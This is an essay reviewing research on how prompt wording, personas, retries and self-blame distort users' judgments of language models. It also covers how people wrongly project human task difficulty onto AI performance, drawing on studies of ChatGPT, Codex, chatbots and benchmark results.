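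Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, got a more negative result with open models, some of them small and fairly old. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this directly.

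### Better writing without better facts

Hu and colleagues also tested the same kinds of persona on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks where another language model scores each answer out of ten. Long expert personas raised the scores in five of eight categories, including writing, and lowered them in coding, maths and the humanities. The gains help explain why personas are so popular, but each category has only ten tasks, so the smaller changes may well be noise.

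In two examples, a persona improved the model's writing but made its maths worse. Asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report, the model wrote a short, adequate message without a persona and scored 7. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a greeting and a list of specific points for the supervisor to comment on, and scored 9. Asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, the model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a maths persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

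A phrase in the prompt changes the probabilities of the words that follow. There are many ways to write a good email, and a phrase that makes formal or detailed wording more likely can improve the result. A probability question about dice has one right answer, and calling the model a mathematician adds no information about that answer.

The best evidence from 2026 models fits this account. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, but not the leading models of the time. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt ended by calling the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. Three other language models then compared the results of the two wordings without knowing which was which.

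The "world-class" version won 61.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. It won 74.4% for essays but only 54.4% for translations, which was not clearly different from chance. A translation has to keep the meaning of the original, so a change of style can improve it less.

This effect is real but easy to overinterpret. The study compared two flattering descriptions, so it doesn't show how either would do against no persona. The 61.2% also excludes ties, which can be common. In the study's largest comparison, which addressed a different question, the judges had no preference in more than half of the pairs. Language models did all the judging, so we don't know how many human readers would notice the difference.

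Urging the model to do its best worked better still, winning 76.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. It also made the text longer, by about 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Length can't fully explain the result, because a separate model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations as more fluent. Promising rewards had no detectable effect. Zhou and Ackerman worked out which outcomes each model consistently chose over others, such as saving many lives, then promised those outcomes for the best work. The resulting texts were no better than those written when the promised outcomes were ones the model had ranked low.

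Steyvers and colleagues found that people have more confidence in longer answers even when they are no more accurate. In Kumar and Dobariya's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 2,195 tokens in reply to polite prompts and 1,222 in reply to neutral ones, but its accuracy was 87.7% with the polite prompts and 88.2% with the neutral ones. A user who added the polite opening might well have trusted the longer reply more, with no better chance of a right answer.

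### Saying what the task requires

The advice to be clear and specific is more likely to be true, because the model needs to know the requirements and may not be able to guess those the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that 41.1% of the time, models met requirements that the prompt left out, so users can often omit them without a problem. But when the researchers changed the model or the wording, prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to get worse, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

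*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) measured the effect of adding details that a prompt leaves out. Three operators gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok bare prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", then versions that added a role or rules, context and the format of the answer. The average score rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. Coding improved most, from 4.67 to 7.83, but its bare prompt was "Generate code for user input", which nobody could do well without guessing what it meant.

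I wouldn't put much weight on the size of these gains. The study had only four tasks, and the people who ran the chatbots also scored the answers, so their expectations could have affected the scores. The study also didn't test the parts of the checklist separately, so the role could have contributed to the gains.

In the OSWorld result described earlier, clearer instructions made a GPT-5 agent more consistent. This is stronger evidence because a script did the grading, but the researchers could see that script when they rewrote the instructions. An ordinary user has to work out the requirements alone, a skill that some researchers have tried to teach.

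More detail isn't always better, either. Yang and colleagues found that listing every requirement didn't consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only so many instructions at once. A method that took the requirements into account when improving the prompt did 4.8% better on average than the alternatives they tested. In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 150 papers and blog posts on prompting, then tested recommended improvements on reasoning tasks. They also found that a single improvement often worked better than several combined.

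## How trial and error misleads users about the prompt and the model

Suppose a user asks a model for a spreadsheet formula, and the formula doesn't work. The user adds "think carefully" to the request and sends it again. It works this time, so the user concludes that "think carefully" helps with formulas. But if the model gets this formula right half the time with or without the phrase, the second attempt would have had the same 50% chance of working without it.

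Each retry raises the chance that a user will learn a false lesson about wording. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, whatever the wording, a user who tries up to three wordings has an 87.5% chance of finding one that seems to work. People usually stop once they get a good answer, so the last wording they tried is the one that seems to have worked. They also tend to reword after bad answers, so the next answer will be better on average whatever they change.

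Some users retry with almost the same prompt. In one chat from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with only the word "Best" added. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up, and that users judged 30% of those conversations to be failures, compared with 12% of those without follow-ups. Many follow-ups are new questions, but the gap suggests that many others are attempts to fix a bad answer.

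### The missing rerun

The user can't tell whether the new wording helped without rerunning the original prompt as a control. If the original works on a second try, its first failure may just have been bad luck.

A single success with the new wording is weak evidence that it works better. Suppose the original prompt works half the time, and the user thinks it equally likely that the new wording makes no difference or that it raises the success rate to 80%. One success should raise the user's confidence in the new wording from 50% to only 62%. Eight successes in ten runs should raise it to 87%. This calculation assumes the user knows that the original works half the time, which they can learn only by rerunning it. Even a difference that persists over many reruns may apply only to that one question, given the unpredictable swings in the Wharton tests.

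The reruns should be in new conversations. In the same conversation, the model also receives its earlier failed answer, so the attempts aren't independent. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) adds that small random differences build up over several turns, even at temperature zero.

How much of the variation in a model's answers comes from chance depends on what the user is judging. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten versions of a prompt asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each version 100 times per model. When average differences between models are set aside, chance accounts for about 18% of the remaining variance in the originality of the ideas, but about 69% in the number of ideas. Half of the versions added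 something substantial, such as an example or a persona, so chance would probably account for a larger share if a user changed only a few words.

Whether differences between prompts stand out from chance also depends on the task. *p1* (2026) tested system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, chance outweighed the differences between system prompts, but on IFBench, a test of following instructions, some system prompts were clearly better than others.

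Users who switch models after one failed attempt and then get a better answer also can't tell whether the second model suits the request better or the improvement was due to chance. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), nine models answered 497 requests five times each. Chance accounted for 25% of the variance in how useful the answers were, and the tendency of particular models to suit particular requests accounted for 24%.

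### How often people rerun a prompt

Many of the Copilot users whom Seymour and colleagues interviewed expected the same prompt to get the same answer, so rerunning it would seem pointless. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) recorded what people do when a prompt fails. In the study, 120 students who had taken one programming course tried to get working code from Codex, a model OpenAI first released in 2021. Each student saw examples of what a function should do, described it in words, and immediately saw whether the code passed the tests. Only 24% of attempts succeeded, but students eventually solved 57% of the problems.

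Students resubmitted an unchanged prompt in only 107 cases, or 4.2%. In 86 of those cases Codex wrote a different function, and eight reruns solved the problem. Some students found the variation disturbing, and one asked, "But if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?"

The opposite happened in 104 submissions, where students edited the prompt and got the same wrong code back. Khurana and colleagues also saw users try different phrasings, get nearly identical answers and fail to understand why. The 87.5% figure doesn't apply in such cases because the attempts aren't independent.

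Professional programmers seem to rerun prompts more often, at least when it takes only a click. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied early-2025 logs from a Google tool that edits code on request and has a retry button. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt exactly, and one programmer sent the same prompt up to 13 times. When programmers revised a prompt for the same task, they usually changed little. Nam and colleagues think the programmers were weighing the effort of writing a better prompt against the likely benefit. A programmer who reruns a prompt to save effort still sees how much the output varies.

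### Why a coincidence looks like a cause

Psychologists have studied the same mistake, called a causal illusion, with drugs, buttons and lotteries. A person believes that an action produced an outcome that would have happened just as often without it. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) explains that the correct test is to compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause. The table applies this test to a phrase that has no effect.

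| | User who keeps a full record | User in the retry loop | User who always adds the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts with the phrase | 80 good answers, 20 bad | 1 good answer, 0 bad | 80 good answers, 20 bad |
| Prompts without it | 80 good answers, 20 bad | 0 good answers, 1 bad | None |
| Apparent effect on success rate | 0 points | +100 points | Unknown |

In a typical experiment, participants see records of 40 to 50 patients with an invented disease and rate a drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). In these records, patients recover equally often with and without the drug. People often rate it as somewhat effective anyway, and they rate it higher when recovery is common or when most of the patients took it.

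Frequent success also makes people overestimate the effect of their own actions. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes an experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which participants pressed a button that had no effect on a green light. They were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often. If this carries over to prompting, useless phrases will look more effective as models improve, because more of the prompts containing them will succeed, though people will also have fewer failed prompts to reword.

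People's choice of tests can strengthen the illusion. In *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, participants chose which patients received a medicine that did nothing. They tended to give it to most patients, and believers in the paranormal gave it even more often. This makes sense if the medicine might work, but it meant participants saw few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Similarly, someone who needs a spreadsheet formula by noon may keep a phrase that seems to help, because leaving it out looks like a needless risk, and so not see how the model does without it.

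*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) examines a related error, in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds warrant. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that had features of skilled tasks, such as choice, familiarity and involvement. One study compared people who chose their own lottery ticket with people who didn't. Prompting has all three features and also takes some real skill, so users will find it harder than lottery players to tell how much of their success is luck.

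These effects may be smaller than the classic studies suggest. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate Langer's effect in four experiments and failed each time. The effect of frequent success on causal judgments has held up better, but *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* criticises the usual way of measuring it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people can't answer that a drug does harm, so every mistake about a useless drug counts as an overestimate. Still, *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* suggests that extra practice doesn't remove the illusion.

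No one seems to have run the standard experiment on causal illusions with a chatbot, though it would be easy to give people a phrase that makes no difference and ask how much it helps. The closest evidence comes from Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, who saw novices test prompts haphazardly, the kind of behaviour that should produce such illusions.

At least one belief that students formed by trial and error later failed a test. Some students using Codex decided that programming terms made it work better. One had forgotten to say that a function should return something. After the student added this, a return statement appeared in the code. The student concluded that "computerized words" gave more control, but the added information could explain the change. Another student had moved towards technical terms but admitted that "there wasn't really any evidence behind that".

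*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then tested the terms directly. The researchers took prompts from the same experiment, swapped technical terms for everyday ones and the reverse, and ran the edited prompts many times on two Llama 3.1 models. Some loose terms made the results worse, such as "set" for a list, because a set is a different thing in Python. But replacing students' loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results. Nguyen and colleagues had agreed with the students that sounding like a programmer was important.

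### Excusing the model's failures

A user who blames the first prompt for a failure may not lower their opinion of the model. In the study by Seymour and colleagues, participants who blamed their own wording thought Copilot would have found what they wanted if their prompt had been more specific or otherwise better.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how self-blame could inflate a reliability estimate. Let *p* be the true success rate, and let *b* be the share of failures that the user excuses as bad prompting and leaves out of the count. The success rate that the user perceives is then:

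*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and the user excuses half of the 40 failures, they remember 60 successes in 80 attempts, or 75%. Their estimate is 15 percentage points too high even though they have counted every success correctly.

| True success rate | User excuses a quarter of failures | User excuses half | User excuses three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
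| 30% | 36% | 46% | 63% |
| 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 97% |

No one seems to have measured *b* for real users, and it probably varies a lot. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), many people who used AI for emotional support held the user mainly responsible for bad outcomes. But someone can feel responsible for following bad advice and still think less of the model that gave it.

The students who used Codex were less forgiving of its failures. When asked what problems they had run into, they most often said that Codex didn't understand them (91 mentions, compared with 41 of their own struggles). Those who succeeded less often also rated it as less reliable, though the correlation was weak.

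Some people make the opposite mistake and give up on a model after a few failures. *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, a forum post, argues that newcomers test a chatbot with tricky questions, see it get a detail wrong and dismiss it as a toy, while experienced users forgive occasional errors because they find it so useful. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the users with the most evidence about a model's failures are also the most willing to excuse them.

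### When the prompt really is to blame

Users who blame their prompts are often right. For each programming problem, Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts a prompt needed to convey, such as that the function should round a bill to two decimal places. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they included every fact, compared with 40% when they left out at least one. The gap may overstate the effect of the missing facts, because the researchers based the lists partly on what successful prompts contained.

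Students often misjudged what was wrong with a prompt. When they kept getting failures they had already seen, their prompts were usually missing a fact, but three quarters of their edits only reworded or trimmed the facts already there. About one in nine of the edits that led to success changed no information, so a student who made one could easily have credited the new wording for a success that was due to luck.

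Nam and colleagues examined 72 failed requests to Google's code editor. They showed a language model the edit the programmer had wanted and had it write a better prompt, which produced the right result in 43 cases. Rerunning the original prompt might also have fixed some of those. In five of the 72 cases, they could find nothing wrong with the original prompt, and some other edits were too complicated to describe in a short prompt.

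Even when a user blames only prompts that really were at fault, leaving out the failures gives the wrong number. Suppose the 100 attempts in the earlier example break down like this:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 clear prompts | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 30 vague prompts | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| All 100 prompts | 60 | 40 | 60% |

If the user excuses the 20 failures on vague prompts, their estimate is still 75%. That is too high even for clear prompts, because it includes the ten times a vague prompt happened to work.

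The 71% and the 60% are both correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The 71% success rate with good prompts is relevant to a user deciding whether to spend time learning to write better ones. When deciding whether to check the next answer, a user should go by the success rate with the prompts they actually write, which is 60% unless their prompts have improved.

These two rates can differ widely. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that every problem in their study had a working description. But when they ran the students' own prompts repeatedly on StarCoder, a model nearly as capable as Codex, the average success rate was 22%.

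The best prompt may also be obvious only to someone who has seen the right answer. When Nam and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts without showing it the edit the programmer wanted, the rewrites fixed only about 27% of a separate set of 33 failures. A user who has learned to state the rounding rule can reasonably stop counting the failures caused by leaving it out, as long as they also stop counting the successes they got without it.

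## Why success on a hard task makes people expect success on easy ones

Even a user who has counted a model's successes and failures correctly has to guess how it will do on untried tasks. People have a lot of practice making such guesses about each other. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, and someone who can't add up the bill probably can't solve the equations. Human-difficulty projection means applying this reasoning to a model, by assuming that the same tasks are hard or easy for it as for people.

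Success on a hard task can be a poor guide to success on easy ones. AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), several leading models gave the wrong number when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

### One ability and one scale of difficulty

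Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, formalise this reasoning using the statistics behind standardised exams. The person judging an AI model assumes that it has a single level of ability and that each task has a level of difficulty. They also assume that the chance of success depends only on these two things, rising with ability and falling with difficulty.

A further assumption is that as tasks get harder, a strong solver's success rate falls proportionally more slowly than a weak solver's. Success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

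This is a sensible way to judge people. It goes wrong for AI when the judge uses the wrong scale of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that someone thinks a task has for an AI as:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). In this account, people start from what they know about how hard tasks are for humans and adjust it using what they have noticed about the AI. The less clearly they can see which tasks are hard for the AI, the closer *λ* is to 1.

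An example shows how far one success can spread. Suppose a user thinks that a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, with these success rates:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard tasks | 60% | 10% |
| Easy tasks | 95% | 70% |

Before seeing any results, the user should expect success on 82.5% of easy tasks, the average of 95% and 70%. Then the model solves one hard task. A strong model is six times as likely as a weak one to do so, so the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to 86%. The expected success rate on easy tasks becomes 0.857 × 95% + 0.143 × 70%, or 91.4%. The next table gives the same calculation for each result the user might see first.

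| First result | Probability that the model is strong | Expected success on easy tasks | Expected success on hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 50% | 82.5% | 35% |
| Success on a hard task | 86% | 91% | 53% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 84% | 39% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% | 78% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 74% | 17% |

The hard success raises the estimate for easy tasks by about nine points, and the easy success raises it by only two. So this user becomes more confident about easy tasks by watching the model do a hard one than by watching it do an easy one. (People may also remember hard successes better, which would strengthen the effect.)

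The arithmetic is correct if the model is one of these two kinds. But if it succeeds on 66% of tasks, whether they are easy or hard for people, the 91% estimate is 25 points too high, and more evidence may make it worse. After watching the model attempt many easy and hard tasks, the user would become almost certain that it was strong, because a weak model would hardly ever solve two thirds of the hard ones. The user would then expect 95% success on easy tasks, despite having seen the model fail a third of them. Keeping a separate count for easy tasks would avoid this problem.

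### Predicting how ChatGPT does on school maths

Dreyfuss and Raux found a model with roughly this flat pattern. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the adults, and its accuracy wasn't correlated with how hard the adults found the problems. It missed about a fifth of both the easy problems and the hard ones.

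They then asked 911 people to try ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person instead of ChatGPT. More accurate estimates earned more money on average.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | All problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted for a person | about 85% | about 30% | 64% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | 80% |
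| ChatGPT's actual score | about 80% | about 80% | 82% |

The average estimate for ChatGPT was almost exactly right, but these people were not well calibrated. They expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

As problems got harder, participants' predictions of success fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. Participants may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but Dreyfuss and Raux think the gentler decline partly reflects a belief that machines are better at maths in general. Among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of other people's maths, predictions for people fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

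The next part of the experiment tested how beliefs change. After exclusions, 809 participants judged ChatGPT and 231 judged people. They estimated the chance of success on one problem, saw the result on a different problem that was either easy or hard, and then revised their estimate. As the theory predicts, success on a hard problem raised estimates more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. For ChatGPT, the fitted results imply that making the observed problem 80 points harder increased the rise after a success by about 13 points but reduced the fall after a failure by only about 6.

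These results don't directly show that a hard success makes people expect more easy successes. Dreyfuss and Raux always asked for predictions about a hard problem, because estimates for easy ones were already so high that they had little room to rise. Asking only about hard problems also allows another explanation for the larger rise after a hard success, as Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge. People may generalise more between similar problems, and two hard problems are more alike than a hard one and an easy one. Similarity can't explain the results for failures, because failure on an easy problem affected predictions more than failure on a hard one, even though the easy problem was less like the one being predicted. The failures are therefore better evidence for the single-ability theory, though their effect was smaller.

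### Giving the AI the easy work too

Better evidence that people carry success over to easy tasks comes from a second experiment, in which Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose who should solve a problem, a person or an AI. They selected the problems to give these success rates:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Participants could learn this from 60 practice choices, 30 for easy problems and 30 for hard ones, after each of which they saw whether the solver they had picked succeeded. They then made a final choice, for more money, about who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

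In theory, someone who projects completely will never settle on the best plan. When they see the AI beat people at hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and expect it to beat people at easy problems too. They end up giving the AI either every task or none. Someone who gives it none sees no results that could change their mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux expected a human-like AI to encourage this thinking. Half of the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw the same AI described as a "black box", with no human references. Of the 59 participants who saw Morgan, 34% gave the AI all the problems at the end, compared with 15% of the 58 who saw the black box. The best plan was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group.

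The evidence for the first of these results is stronger than for the second. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many of them had misjudged which problems people found harder, so they told the second sample that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. This change makes sense, but they made it after seeing the first results, so I want to see the improvement replicated.

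The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start. The difference in over-adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this, but they changed the name, logo, animation and wording together, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered.

Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants chose the plan that complete projection rules out, so most people can apparently learn an unfamiliar pattern if they see enough results. The mistake also had only a small effect on the score. Giving the AI all 20 final problems would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. Many people would struggle to notice a difference that small, and they might take more care if they were penalized for each wrong answer.

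### When mistakes look strange

Projection can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData. Dewey compared each user's question with the questions in a library and displayed the answer to the closest match. People at ParentData had checked the answers, so a wrong match gave the user a good answer to a different question.

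Some of these mismatches look much stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much odder. Dreyfuss and Raux selected five pairs of such errors from real conversations. Parents had rated the two errors in each pair as about equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

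They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers from Dewey followed by two errors, either both reasonable or both strange. Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange errors than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who saw strange errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Few parents in either group used Dewey in the next three weeks: only about 6 (1.3%) of those who saw strange errors and 15 (3.3%) of the others.

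Dreyfuss and Raux argue that parents lost too much trust in the chatbot Dewey. Dewey's measure of similarity differs from a person's, so an odd mismatch is weak evidence of how often Dewey fails, and users rated a large majority of its answers as very useful. This argument is reasonable for Dewey, but the parents had no way to know how it worked. With a different chatbot, strange errors might be a sign that something is badly wrong.

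People don't always react more strongly to failures on easy tasks than to failures on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones. The difference was not statistically significant, though failures on simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how much AI helps them more than failures on complex ones did.

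The bids may not have been sensitive enough to show an effect. As failures rose from one in ten to five in ten, the average payout from using the tool would fall from 45 cents to 25, but bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. The average also combines bids for simple and complex diagrams. Participants who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving their average almost unchanged. They would then have learned the tool's real pattern and stopped projecting. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with an unhuman pattern of errors as long as they can see the pattern clearly.

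Ordinary use may not make the pattern so clear. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about matters such as risk, patience and sharing money. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. These problems had no right answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about difficulty, but it gives little reason to expect experience alone to correct projection.

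### How far one answer changes expectations

The single-ability theory has to allow for differences between subjects, since few people would expect a model that can do hard physics to know Japanese poetry. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured which tasks people treat as related. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

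For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs in later rounds. So the full set of judgments contains many more changes than a random set would.

A success raises expectations mainly for tasks that seem related to it. Someone who watches a model solve a hard calculus problem will probably expect more of it in arithmetic, but may not expect it to be any better at summarising a contract. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to people seeing ability in maths as closer to ability in physics than in literature.

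The single-ability theory fits better within related subjects. In one example, BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. Over 10,000 random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. A user who works out the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. After seeing the second model solve multivariable calculus, the same user may give it all three kinds of problem. If the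 three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. It will still give twice as many right answers as the first model, so the user is worse off only if the wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the extra right ones.

To look for this effect, they scored eight real models on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. For a user who would rely on an answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

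This reversal is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse for cautious users. The highest and lowest scores at the 99% threshold differed by only 0.013, and GPT-4 still scored highest at the 90% threshold. The comparison also relied on BERT's predictions of people's expectations, so any errors in those predictions would affect the scores. The scores do suggest that GPT-4's much greater accuracy didn't make it easier for people to tell which questions it would get wrong.

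People can also become overconfident in an AI model without seeing it do anything difficult. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a formal model from 2026 in which users know an AI's size, or infer it from the version or price, but overestimate how much that size helps with their own task. These users then put in less effort and check less of the AI's work.

### Where current models still fail at easy tasks

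Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 still show a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Each model tried each task 20 times. The models added three numbers correctly every time, but on average they correctly counted the zeros in a table of 150 digits only 27% of the time and correctly copied a string of nine symbols from an image 37% of the time.

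Belotti and colleagues describe counting zeros as less demanding for people than addition, but they didn't test any people. The models also scored only 25% on small sudoku puzzles, which people also find hard. Some failures may have occurred because the test counted an answer as wrong if the model used more than 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning. The best models did much better than average, with Gemini 3.1 Pro counting the zeros correctly 85% of the time. Newer versions usually beat older ones.

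AI models still often make mistakes with images. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting the separate regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Both models now have successors, and the puzzles focus on one kind of weakness, so these scores don't show how often a model would fail on ordinary images.

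Results on longer computer tasks are mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compares how long a skilled person would need for each of 108 tasks with the average performance of five AI agents.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that were hard for the agents |
| --- | --- |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Someone who judged difficulty for these agents by what people find hard would correctly expect them to do worse on longer tasks, but would badly overestimate them on short ones. Only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for the agents. For example, they had trouble closing a pop-up window that moved around the screen. A person can do this easily, but the agents worked from occasional screenshots, and by the time they clicked, the window had moved. Earlier research on software tasks found that agents' success depended mainly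 on how long the task would take a person, so human difficulty may be a better guide for programming than for using a desktop.

In the most recent comparison, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions in November 2026. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the types that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for the models.

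The way the researchers chose their questions may have contributed to this reversal. They kept a question only if it had made at least one of five earlier models fail. A logic question has to be tricky to make a model that is good at logic fail, and people will find it tricky too. But a photograph of a bunch of keys may be enough to make a model miscount. So the negative correlation may not hold for the questions people normally ask.

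Other studies find that people and models have difficulty with some of the same tasks. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people with small language models on deliberately confusing computer code. Accuracy on each task correlated with human accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47 for models trained to reason before answering, and at close to zero for the other models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that 142 people and 46 models made similar errors in everyday reasoning about cause and effect. The most accurate models outperformed the people, but their answers were less like the people's.

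The errors that stronger models still make may therefore be less like human errors. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports this, and also finds that as models reason for longer, the length of their reasoning increasingly tracks how hard a problem is for people rather than how likely the model is to fail. A user who sees a model reason at length about a hard problem and answer an easy one at once could easily be misled into trusting the quick answer.

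### When projection gives nearly the right answer

A user can reason badly about a strong model and still estimate its reliability accurately. The five best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues got 96% to 98% of the elementary questions right on a single try. Human testers, also working without tools, got 91% on the 136 questions from which the researchers built the set. So a user who sees one of these models solve a hard problem and then expects at least 95% success on elementary ones won't be far wrong. The researchers chose questions likely to make models fail, so the same models should do even better on ordinary easy questions.

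This accuracy doesn't depend on difficulty in the way the user imagines. Among the final questions, the 18 models did slightly worse on those that all four human testers had solved (89% correct) than on those that one tester had missed (93%). The best models succeed on easy tasks mostly because they now succeed on nearly everything in the test. How easy a question looks to a person is a poor predictor of whether these models will fail on it.

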